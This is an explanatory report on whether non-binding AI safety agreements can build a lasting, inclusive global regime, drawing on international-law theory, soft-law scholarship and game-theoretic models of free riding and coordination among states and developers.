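# Can non-binding international AI safety agreements produce a lasting and inclusive global regime?

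## What are non-binding AI safety agreements, and what would a lasting, inclusive regime be?

Non-binding AI safety agreements are public commitments on AI safety by governments or companies that create no duty under international law. Examples are the declarations that governments sign at AI summits, the safety policies that AI companies publish, the code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies issued for AI developers in 2023, and resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. Nearly all international agreements between governments on AI safety are non-binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists one treaty among the main international instruments, which the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the European Union) opened for signature in September 2024. The rest are soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct but are weak in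 legal obligation, precision, or the authority they give anyone to interpret and apply them. The European Union's AI Act binds companies, but it applies only to the EU market.

International AI governance relies heavily on voluntary agreements because AI models cross borders and few companies build them. WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024) collects 29 short essays from a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and the Shenzhen Association for Science and Technology. In it, the legal scholar Ji Weidong puts the American and Chinese share of released large models at more than 80 percent. Most other governments must deal with systems whose developers they cannot inspect. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, points out in the same collection that fixing a problem in one country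 does not stop it from spreading to others. The rules therefore have to be international, but those that exist are voluntary. Can they grow into a regime that lasts, gives countries with little AI industry a real part, and changes what developers and governments do?

### What a treaty adds to a promise

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the standard account of how treaties differ from non-binding political commitments. A state that joins a treaty must carry it out in good faith, whatever its domestic law says and even if its preferences change. If it breaks the treaty, a state harmed by the breach can bring a legal claim, demand reparation, and take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. If a state breaks a political commitment, others can respond only politically, by complaining, appealing to shared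 norms, or ending their cooperation.

It is less clear whether this matters much in practice when no court can enforce the treaty, and Abbott and colleagues left the question open. They did observe that governments take great care over which kind of text they sign, which suggests that governments think the choice makes a difference.

Whether an international agreement is binding depends on what the parties intend. Lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. The states that signed the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security, specified that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. A 1992 text on forests has the disclaimer in its title, "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus". AI texts mostly use softer labels such as "recommendation",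 "principles" or "declaration". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) classes both the G20's AI principles and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics as political commitments without legal force.

Both texts also address governments, as most international law does. A treaty on AI would bind the states that joined it, and its duties would reach a developer only once one of those states wrote them into national law. A company's own pledge applies to the company directly, but no other party could hold the company to it under international law.

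### Obligation, precision, delegation

Agreements differ in more than whether they are binding. Abbott and colleagues grade them along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes, and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently. For example, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority.

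Five AI instruments come out roughly like this on the same scale:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (summit declaration) | Low | Low: names risks, prescribes little conduct | Low: creates no body |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 version (company pledge) | Low: the company can rewrite it | Fairly high: specific measures for each level of capability | Low: the company judges itself |
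| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Low: voluntary guidance for developers | Low to moderate: lists actions, leaves the means open | Low |
| General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025 | Low | Low on how developers should behave | Moderate: sets up a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 (treaty) | High, once in force | Low | Low: a follow-up mechanism |

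The grades are coarse, and Abbott and colleagues warn against reading their own grades as a strict ranking. They also do not claim that more legalization is better, since a softer form sometimes suits the parties' diverse interests.

The company pledge is the most precise text in the table. Michael Sellitto of the AI developer Anthropic describes the 2023 version in the WFEO-CEIT collection. It defined a series of "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and attached stricter security, testing and deployment measures to each. If the company could not mitigate a significant risk, it would pause further scaling of the model or withhold it from use. But Anthropic wrote the levels, decided which one a model had reached, and had yet to define the higher ones. (Whether companies have kept such pledges is a separate matter.)

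The Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly resolution have equally little legal force. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Institutions like these can keep working after an agreement is made, a difference that is missed when agreements are classified only as binding or non-binding.

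Vagueness, too, can have different effects depending on who interprets the rule. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision, which counts towards legalization, may go with low delegation, because a detailed mandate leaves an institution little to decide. A loose rule gives power to a capable body that has the authority to interpret it. Most AI agreements have no such body, so the states and companies they are meant to constrain interpret the rules themselves.

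### Binding is not the same as precise or enforced

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the only AI treaty, and it shows that a binding agreement can still leave governments much discretion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) explains that a framework convention sets out principles and leaves stricter and more detailed standards to national law. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to adopt "appropriate" measures, graduated by the severity and likelihood of harm, and to ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, so two governments could do very different things and both claim to comply.

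Each party declares how it will address the risks from private companies. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, the stage at which developers first learn what a new model can do.

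This leaves little that applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules aimed at general-purpose models and concluded that negotiating or signing the Convention created no such obligations for the eight jurisdictions in its sample that had done so. A government could probably ratify the Convention without changing its leading developers' practices.

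The treaty is not yet in force either. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the European Union, but only one of the five ratifications it needs, which came from the Union in May.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of their definition of legalization, because almost no international institution is backed by a sovereign that can compel obedience. Many arms control treaties even let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In this report, a binding agreement is therefore one that creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, whether or not anyone enforces them. The Framework Convention is binding by the three-dimensional definition, but it is also fairly soft because its precision and delegation are low.

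A precise agreement is not necessarily a stringent one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles an hour. A precise limit of 55 would not change their speed, while a vague instruction to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. The relevant measure here is an agreement's depth, or how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done anyway. An agreement can score high on all three dimensions and still be shallow.

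### Tests that an agreement could fail

A regime is the set of principles, rules, procedures and institutions around which states' expectations converge on one issue. Having many documents does not establish one. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that there are many AI frameworks, but that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant efforts. Expectations have converged if, when a government or company departs from a rule, others object and it feels it has to justify itself in terms of that rule, but not if the departure goes unremarked.

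A lasting regime continues to operate and shape conduct after changes of government, shifts of power and advances in the technology. Regular meetings are weak evidence of this, because diplomats can keep a meeting going long after it has stopped affecting anything. A better test is whether the reports, model tests or restraint that the agreement produced continue after a particular shock, such as an election in a leading signatory or a generation of models that the drafters did not foresee. The agreement fails if they stop or no longer cover the models that pose the risk. The AI summits have already been through both political and technical shocks.

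For a regime to be inclusive, affected countries need an invitation, a share in setting the rules, the means to apply them and a share of the benefits. Evidence of this would be a provision adopted because a country without frontier developers pressed for it, an office in such a country whose staff can test a model or use someone else's tests, or a benefit that has already arrived. A regime with none of these is not inclusive, however many members it has. A country can also have one part of inclusion without the others. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) records that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to draft the Framework Convention. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, only Uruguay among the five had signed by October 2026, and no African state had.

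Effectiveness is the hardest to establish. An agreement is effective if it causes developers or governments to act more safely than they would have without it, and nobody can observe what they would have done. A company that pledges to test its models and then tests them has complied, but if it was already testing them, the pledge had no effect. Useful evidence would be that participants changed their conduct in the direction the agreement called for after joining it, while comparable companies or governments outside it did not.

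Success on one test can cause failure on another. K4DD, a British research programme on development and diplomacy, says in *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) that non-binding agreements are quicker to adopt and easier to adapt, and that they attract more participants because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance. But the lack of a penalty also makes the text easier to ignore, and negotiators who want everyone on board have a reason to weaken the content until nobody objects. K4DD counts 193 signatories to UNESCO's Recommendation and rates it among the most inclusive and "theoretically effective" AI instruments. By the tests above, the number of signatories alone does not show that it is inclusive or effective.

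An agreement can also become more durable by requiring less. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and describes them as "practical and flexible enough to stand the test of time". Flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months. But a principle such as transparency will outlast any technology partly because almost any conduct can be described as consistent with it. The vaguer a text is, the weaker its survival is as evidence that it affects what governments or companies do.

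### Who is in the long tail

"Long-tail regions" is not a standard term, and diplomats and researchers more often write of the Global South, the Global Majority or developing countries. It comes from statistics, where a long-tailed distribution has a few very large values at the head and many small ones in the tail. *Generative AI Disproportionately Harms Long Tail Users*, a four-page article by Maung Maung, McBride and colleagues in the magazine *Computer* (November 2024), applies the idea to countries. Its "big head" countries have stable democracies, robust governance and a language with plenty of training data. Its "long tail" countries are low-resource, fragile and marginalised, and many are in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Caribbean and South America.

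That definition combines language, politics and wealth, which do not always go together. For judging a regime, it is more useful to define long-tail regions as the many countries and language communities that each have a small share of AI development, data, customers and expertise, but together hold much of the world's population. One such country is seldom a big enough market for a company to adapt its safety work to, or important enough for negotiators to need its signature.

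This is why the Global South is the wrong substitute for the tail. It includes India and Brazil, which have a weight in AI diplomacy that most countries lack. Maung Maung and colleagues name China, India and Brazil as exceptions to the rule that regulation of generative AI comes from Europe and North America. India also chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, in 2024. In the WFEO-CEIT collection, Lyantoniette Chua, the founder of a Southeast Asian AI governance network, comes closer with the term "non-G20 nations", which excludes both India and Brazil. Even that term is imprecise, because the tail includes speakers of many of India's smaller languages, though not India as a state. An agreement that wins over India and Brazil may seem to include the Global South while containing nothing that a health ministry in Malawi could use.

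Two essays in the WFEO-CEIT collection address separate parts of the question of whether non-binding agreements can produce a lasting and inclusive regime, but none addresses the whole question. Robert Trager and Fynn Heide, who work on AI governance in Britain, argue that all states should have a voice in regulating AI because all are affected by it, even though only some lead its development. Charlotte Siegmann and Daniel Privitera treat safe AI as a global public good. Each state can benefit from other states' safety efforts without contributing, which economists call free riding, and they conclude that treaties are necessary to curb it.

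Maung Maung and colleagues come closest to the question's wording in their conclusion, which welcomes the international talks as steps towards a "sustainable AI safety regime", with "sustainable" meaning lasting. They add that the risks in long-tail countries persist because these efforts are "nascent and non-binding". They do not argue for this causal claim, and an earlier passage in their paper makes it less obvious than it sounds. Many long-tail countries, they write, could not effectively enforce even their own national laws on generative AI, because the large technology companies have revenues greater than most of these countries' annual output.

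## Why do governments choose agreements that do not bind them?

Governments often make agreements that do not bind them, even on grave matters. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and points out that they resolved the Cuban missile crisis. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, find that in American practice non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the "executive agreements" that presidents use in their place. Large companies, by contrast, normally want contracts they can enforce in court. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors settle for less after months of negotiating with a major supplier.

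There are six main arguments for choosing non-binding AI agreements over treaties, and some are stronger than others. The choice is puzzling because international promises are hard to enforce, and a treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make. A government that wants others to keep their word on AI would therefore seem to have good reason to ask for one.

### Speed and revision

Lipson argues that governments choose informal agreements to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change the terms later. AI policy illustrates the speed. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on matters such as security testing, and by the end of the year the G7 had built its code of conduct on them (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). The Council of Europe's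 AI treaty, by contrast, was still not in force two years after it opened for signature.

It is less clear how much of such a delay the legal form causes. Guzman and Meyer think scholars have overrated ratification as an explanation for why governments choose non-binding agreements. Authoritarian governments seldom face a legislature that can stop them, a British-style cabinet controls its parliament, and an American president can make some binding agreements without asking Congress. Guzman and Meyer also deny that a non-binding text is formally easier to amend. If 28 governments had to agree on the first version, the same 28 will usually have to agree on the second.

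Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law makes it easier for a powerful state to depart openly from a rule and wait for others to follow. Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states whose non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States decided that this restriction no longer made sense, negotiated its own deal with India in 2005 and 2006, and changed its domestic law to match. Other members objected strongly, but the group allowed the trade in September 2008. Guzman and Meyer argue that states will accept this way of updating rules when they doubt that current rules will suit the future, doubt that they could renegotiate them, and can expect one state or a small like-minded group to take the lead.

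AI clearly meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the last, because the United States and China could both lead and are hardly like-minded, and Guzman and Meyer warn that cooperation can break down when several states each push their own amendment. Even when the method works, it gives up some of the formal equality of states for efficiency, so a country with no AI industry would have to live with amendments made by other states.

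The ease of making non-binding agreements has another drawback. A government that uses political capital to get a treaty ratified shows that it is serious. Verdier argues in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that informal arrangements remove this signal, so a state willing to cooperate cannot tell a like-minded partner from one that means to exploit it.

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

States are reluctant to accept a duty when they cannot estimate how much it will burden them. Kerry and colleagues base much of their case for flexible AI governance on this point, and mention that the coding ability of large language models surprised even the developers.

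Guzman and Meyer give the most careful version of the argument, which they call loss avoidance. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but when a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers and nobody gains what it loses. A treaty therefore helps the parties when they comply only because it is binding, and hurts them when one of them breaks it anyway, because the loss is larger than it would have been under a softer promise. If the first case has probability *p* and compliance is then worth *G*, and the second has probability *q* and adds a loss of *L*, the treaty is the better choice only when *pG* is greater than *qL*.

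A fast-moving technology probably raises *q*, since a government that cannot foresee the next generation of models cannot be sure of keeping its promise. But it may also raise *G*, because compliance is worth a great deal if the models turn out to be dangerous. In that case, the same inequality favours a treaty.

Guzman and Meyer reject the simpler argument that cautious states choose soft law because it lowers their risk. Soft law loosens a state's own commitment, but it loosens everyone else's too, so whether the state ends up safer varies from case to case. Treaties can also limit a state's risk through escape and exit clauses. Some useful duties hardly depend on measuring the risk from AI. For example, governments could bind themselves to report serious AI incidents to one another without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Uncertainty therefore seems to be a stronger reason for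 caution about fixed technical limits on models than about binding duties to disclose.

### Getting rivals and small states to sign

Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasise in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements to precise and binding ones. One reason is sovereignty costs, the loss of control over sensitive domestic matters. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) list lower sovereignty costs among the standard advantages of soft law in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, and add that companies, agencies and campaign groups can use it directly.

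Both advantages are visible in AI. China and the United States signed the same declaration at Bletchley, and companies, which cannot join treaties, can make pledges. SC 42, the main international committee on technical standards for AI, includes 60 countries and gives each one vote, according to K4DD. Forty-nine governments from outside the G7 have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the G7's code of conduct.

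That last number is less impressive because the 49 joined only after the G7 had adopted the code, so they endorsed a document they had not written. Kerry and colleagues defend this sequence, arguing that the G7 countries are where companies develop and deploy AI fastest, that they have jurisdiction over those companies, and that a small like-minded group can agree quickly. This is a fair point about getting rules written, but it doesn't make the process inclusive, and Kerry and colleagues themselves want broader outreach.

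Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that states may disagree about how formal an organisation should be, and that power then helps decide whose preference wins. On this view, a small state may have signed a non-binding agreement because no binding one was on offer. Even non-binding agreements can leave out what poorer countries need. A draft of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024, proposed money for building AI capacity, managed by the UN Secretariat. The General Assembly replaced this with a call for "international partnerships".

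### Promising more when a miss is not a breach

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), treats legal force as something that negotiators can trade. Guzman and Meyer share his view. In their summary, a state that accepts a non-binding text should be able to get stronger commitments on substance in return. A non-binding agreement can then change behaviour more than a treaty would.

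Whether a more ambitious non-binding agreement achieves more than a treaty depends on how many of its promises people keep. Suppose a treaty requires ten more safety tests than developers would have run anyway, and they run nine of them. A non-binding agreement that asks for thirty extra tests has more effect than the treaty if developers run twelve of them, and less if they run six. Guzman and Meyer accept that soft law affects behaviour less than binding law when everything else is equal, so its extra ambition has to make up the difference.

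There is some sign that non-binding AI commitments are more ambitious than binding ones. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling applied to models still under development, a stage that the Council of Europe's treaty largely exempts. Probably few companies would accept such a promise as an enforceable duty. But companies can also easily drop a promise that isn't enforceable.

How much the missing legal penalty matters depends on why states fail to keep their promises, and two articles reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006) disagree about this. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states often miss their obligations without having decided to cheat, because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks money and staff, or the change takes time. They recommended clearer rules, technical assistance and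 patience, and thought a regime should aim for an acceptable overall level of compliance rather than perfection. This became known as the managerial theory. Chayes and Chayes called states' tendency to comply a background assumption, and thought that no empirical procedure could settle whether it was true.

If they are right, a non-binding agreement gives up little by having no penalties, because compliance never depended on them. They were writing about treaties, though, so their theory supports light enforcement more than it supports having no legal duties. UNESCO's "readiness assessments" are a good example of the managerial approach in AI. UNESCO has worked with Mexico and other governments to find out what they would need to apply its AI recommendations.

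George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996. They agreed that states generally comply with regulatory treaties with little enforcement, but thought this was often because the treaties were shallow. They found that when states break deeper agreements, self-interest and enforcement both play a significant part. This is a serious problem for the argument from ambition, which depends on deep promises lasting without enforcement.

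For AI, the two sides may be right about different parties. A ministry in a low-income country that has endorsed UNESCO's principles but has nobody who can test a model needs help, and threatening it would be pointless. A frontier developer that skips a test it promised to run already has the staff and computers to run it. Other cases fall in between. For example, a developer that promises a model nobody can misuse may fail because no one knows how to build one.

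Making an agreement legally binding can also increase opposition to it. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin (2000) argue that as trade rules became more legalised, better information about them changed how domestic interest groups organised, which could hold back further liberalisation. The earlier, weaker trade regime had been enough to sustain widespread liberalisation. Every company affected by a precise, binding AI rule would likewise know what it stood to lose.

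### Learning by meeting

Rationalist scholars mostly see soft law as an easy way to make bargains. Constructivists think that states partly form their interests by dealing with one another, so they expect soft law to do more. As Shaffer and Pollack describe this view, officials who compare practices and review each other's work develop shared concepts and come to trust one another, and they may do this better when nobody is worried about being sued.

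The OECD's definition of AI is probably the best example, as it has spread to eight countries outside the organisation. Kerry and colleagues also credit years of expert work at the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI with helping the G7 agree faster once generative AI arrived. The Bletchley summit led to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Their staff can compare methods directly.

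But this kind of learning may depend on the results not mattering very much. Shaffer and Pollack describe the Codex Alimentarius, an intergovernmental body that writes voluntary food standards. For decades food scientists ran it as something like a club. Then a 1995 World Trade Organization agreement gave its standards legal weight by letting countries that followed them presume they were complying with trade law. That year the United States forced a vote on hormones in beef, won by 33 to 29 with seven abstentions, and soon brought a trade complaint against the European ban. Governments began to send diplomats and trade officials along with the scientists, and on one Codex committee their number rose from ten in 1992 to 41 in 2001. Talks on genetically modified food ended in deadlock.

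The same could happen to AI standards. The EU's AI Act lets companies use technical standards to show that they comply, and gives preference to international ones. This makes SC 42's work more valuable and gives governments and companies more reason to compete for influence over it.

### Do soft rules harden into law, or take its place?

Many defenders of soft law see it as a first step toward stronger cooperation. Abbott and Snidal, in later work that Shaffer and Pollack discuss, describe three routes: a general framework treaty becomes more precise, an agreement among a few states gains members, or a non-binding text leads to a binding one. International rules on the ozone layer and on bribery took the third route, beginning as soft law and becoming treaties. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank,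 expected voluntary AI principles to come first and binding law to follow "eventually" for some commitments.

For a non-binding agreement to develop into a treaty, the most important condition is that powerful states want roughly the same rule. Shaffer and Pollack think that soft and hard law build on each other mainly in that case, and that the literature is too optimistic because it draws too many of its examples from issues on which the United States and the European Union agreed. Uncertainty also has to fall enough for drafters to know what to require. Finally, the non-binding text needs some definite content, since a treaty that copied the Bletchley Declaration would require little of its parties.

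Raustiala argues that governments still sign many treaties because domestic groups demand them. Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), a post on an international law blog, finds some support for this because soft agreements seem most common in technocratic fields, where such groups are weak. If so, pressure for an AI treaty should grow as the public takes more interest. Guzman and Meyer doubt Raustiala's explanation because experienced campaigners should know that a treaty is not always the stronger tool.

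Finally, the reasons for choosing a non-binding agreement have to be temporary. Governments' ignorance about the technology might be. But Roger finds that governments may also choose informal agreements because a formal body would not survive domestic politics, or because their negotiators want to keep their freedom of action. Successful talks would not by themselves remove either reason.

The opposing claim is that a weak agreement makes a strong one less likely. After a frightening incident, public demand for action may make a treaty possible for a while, but a government can sign a declaration, say that it has acted, and let the chance for a treaty pass. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments often promote soft law deliberately to undermine binding rules they dislike. European governments, unable to get a general exception for film and television in world trade law, backed a Council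 of Europe declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, a UNESCO declaration in 2001, and a UNESCO convention in 2005. The convention was a treaty, but it contained hardly any real obligations and its main use was to weaken world trade rules. The fact that soft law became a treaty is therefore not enough to show that the rules became stronger.

Soft law may lead to hard law or displace it. A treaty that follows a declaration is weak evidence that the declaration led to it, since the same concern may have produced both. A better test would compare all the soft agreements in a field, including those that no binding rules followed, with similar issues where no soft agreement existed, to see where binding rules came sooner. What signatories did next would also help distinguish the two effects. If soft law leads to hard law, we would expect signatories to copy its wording into national bills and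 cite it in treaty proposals. If it displaces hard law, we would expect them to cite it as a reason why no bill or treaty is needed, and the governments keenest on the voluntary text to be those that most oppose a binding one.

The AI record doesn't yet show whether non-binding agreements harden into binding law or displace it. No AI treaty is in force, which is consistent with displacement but also with slow hardening. The EU's AI Act isn't clear evidence that the G7's code hardened, either, because the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the G7 began work on the code.

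### A network in place of a centre

Some recent defenders of voluntary governance even doubt that AI needs a central regime. The Brookings Institution published the fullest statement of this view, by Kerry and colleagues, in February 2025. Cameron Kerry is a former American official, and one of his co-authors, Andrea Renda, works at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions, and Google also funds the Brussels centre. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. K4DD reached a milder conclusion in June 2025, that adaptability makes non-binding mechanisms the favoured form "at least for the moment".

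Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, where data can travel by many paths, so the failure of one does not stop the traffic. They argue that if many overlapping forums try different approaches to AI, some will work, and a deadlock in one would not stop the others. In their view, no single body has the knowledge to do everything, and a central one would be slow and exposed to the rivalry between the United States and China. They also point out that loosely organised groups of engineers, companies and officials have run the internet's technical systems for decades.

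Carnegie's paper favours a similar patchwork but discusses its faults more openly. With nobody in charge, there will be gaps and duplication, governments will be harder to hold to account, and a state that dislikes one forum can go to another or set up its own. Kerry and colleagues do concede that the internet spread harmful information widely and that engineers had to add much of its security afterwards.

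The comparison with internet protocols has a deeper weakness, which is that AI developers may gain by departing from agreed rules. Guzman and Meyer note that voluntary rules work easily when states only need to settle on the same one, because no state then gains by departing from it. Internet protocols are mostly like this, since a computer that ignores them cannot connect. An AI developer that skips a safety test is not cut off in this way, and may reach the market first.

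## When does a voluntary promise hold, and when does it pay to break it?

A voluntary promise holds when each party prefers keeping it to breaking it, given what the others are likely to do. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing, and their standard model comes from work on pollution treaties. No third party can enforce such a treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, worked out how many countries would sign one anyway. The result was discouraging, and it applies to pledges as well as treaties because a state can stay out of either.

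### Ten countries and one precaution

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a linear version of the model that can be worked by hand. Suppose that each of *N* = 10 countries can take a precaution, such as making its developers run expensive safety tests before they release a model. The precaution costs the country that takes it *c* = 7 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of *b* = 2. No country takes the precaution alone, because it would pay 7 to gain 2. If all 10 took it, each would get 20 − 7 = 13, or 130 in total, compared with nothing if none did.

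Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to take the precaution, while each outsider decides alone and therefore doesn't take it. With *k* active members, a member gets 2*k* − 7 and an outsider gets 2*k*. Members gain from acting together only if 2*k* is more than 7, so the agreement needs at least four members. In general, the minimum is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, and *c*/*b* is 3.5 here.

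The agreement also stops growing at four countries. Each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 8, for a total of 52. No member would leave, because the remaining three would get −1 each by carrying on. They would therefore stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider wouldn't join either, because it would get 3 as the fifth member instead of 8 outside. A larger agreement would shrink back to four, because a country that left it would save 7 and lose only 2 while the others carried on.

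The six outsiders free ride and do eight times as well as the members, so each country would like to be one of the six. Barrett shows that if countries chose in turn, the early ones would all stay out and leave the last few to form the agreement.

Changing only the cost of the precaution produces Barrett's most pessimistic result:

| Cost of the precaution | Countries that join | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total | Total if all ten took part |
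|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 34 | 170 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 52 | 130 |
| 13 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 49 | 70 |
| 19 | 10 | 1 | (no outsiders) | 10 | 10 |

All ten countries join only when the precaution is so expensive that cooperation is barely worth having. The agreement would then collapse if any one of them left. When the precaution is cheap and the possible gains are large, cooperation is worthwhile with only two countries, and the other eight have no reason to help.

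Barrett assumes that every member keeps its promise, so cheating doesn't cause this shortfall. Making the agreement legally binding would not fix it, because treaties bind only the states that choose to join them.

In the model, all countries are also alike, which is far from true for AI. Finus and McGinty (2015) let costs and benefits differ between countries and found that the differences can help cooperation, even reversing Barrett's result in some cases. This is encouraging for safety, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier developers, but less so for inclusion, because those two could get most of the benefit of cooperating without anyone else.

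### Giving outsiders a reason to join

Once the agreement in the example has its four members, any further country that joins gives up 7 and gets back 2, leaving it worse off by *c* − *b* = 5. Joining becomes worthwhile if the members can offer one another a benefit worth more than 5 that outsiders can't have. Suppose nine countries are members and this benefit is worth 6. The last country gets 18 if it stays out and 13 + 6 = 19 if it joins, so it joins, and nobody then wants to leave.

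This only works if the members can withhold the benefit. They can't withhold a lower risk of catastrophe from anyone, but they could withhold access to a market, advanced chips or the results of safety tests. They would also have to give the benefit only to countries that take the precaution. Otherwise a country could sign, skip the precaution, and still collect the 6 while saving the 7.

Members must also be willing to withhold the benefit, even though refusing to trade usually hurts both sides. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, although the threat of them did deter free riding on the ozone treaty. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and that not every country outside an agreement is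 one. A country with no AI developers has no safety precautions to take in developing AI, so cutting off its supply of chips for staying out would punish it without making anyone safer.

### When talking is enough

Now suppose the ten countries are deciding whether to adopt a shared standard for testing AI models, and the only benefit is that adopters accept each other's test results. With *k* adopters, each gets 2*k* − 7, as the members did before, but a country that stays out now gets nothing.

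If all ten countries adopt the standard, each gets 13, and a country that dropped it would fall to 0. If none has adopted it, a country that went first would get −5. This is a coordination problem, because both situations are stable but every country prefers the one in which all adopt. Four is again the critical number, but here reaching it leads more countries to adopt. A country that expects three others to adopt gains 1 by adopting too, and each new adopter makes the standard more attractive to the rest.

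Countries hold back only because they doubt that others will adopt, and talking can remove that doubt. Once each government believes that at least three others will adopt, a declaration with no penalties is enough. In the free-riding problem, by contrast, a government that fully trusted the other nine to act would still be better off by 5 if it did nothing.

One of the main hopes for AI diplomacy is that broad dialogue at the United Nations will lead to a permanent mechanism like the climate agreements. Gong Ke, a former president of the engineers' federation, recommends this approach in the preface to the WFEO-CEIT collection. Dialogue should work well for problems like the testing standard. But cutting emissions is a textbook case of free riding, so the climate agreements are an odd model for a strategy that relies on dialogue.

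### Which kind of problem is AI safety?

The two kinds differ in whether one party would gain by stopping while every other party keeps doing its part. If it would, the problem is free riding. Game theorists call the basic form of this a prisoner's dilemma.

Agreeing on methods for testing models is mostly a coordination problem. A developer that follows the common method can use its results in many countries, instead of having to persuade each regulator separately to accept its own method. Governments may still disagree about whose method to adopt, but once most have settled on one, few would gain by leaving it. A common format for reporting AI incidents poses the same kind of problem, as do emergency contact lines between governments, which are useless unless someone answers at the other end.

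Filing the incident reports is different, because a company that reports a failure embarrasses itself, while its competitors learn from the mistake without that embarrassment. Each company would therefore like the others to report. The same goes for running tests thorough enough to delay a release, and for withholding a model that fails them, because the company bears the delay while everyone else gets much of the safety benefit.

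Protecting a model from theft fits neither kind very well. A developer whose model is stolen loses its investment, so it has good reason to guard the model whatever others do. An agreement is needed only for the additional security that would protect the public but isn't worth the cost to the developer.

The temptation to free ride is clearest when the promise is to slow down frontier development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Its main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the level of risk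 depends on all frontier developers and that it would fall behind by slowing down alone. In September the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But their proposals depended on mutual action and, to an extent, on government regulation, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

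We would expect these statements from companies in a prisoner's dilemma, but also from companies that simply didn't want to slow down, since offering to slow down if the others do requires nothing of a company while the others continue. The employees' statement is somewhat better evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because many of the signatories would lose something in a slowdown and they asked for the means to bring one about.

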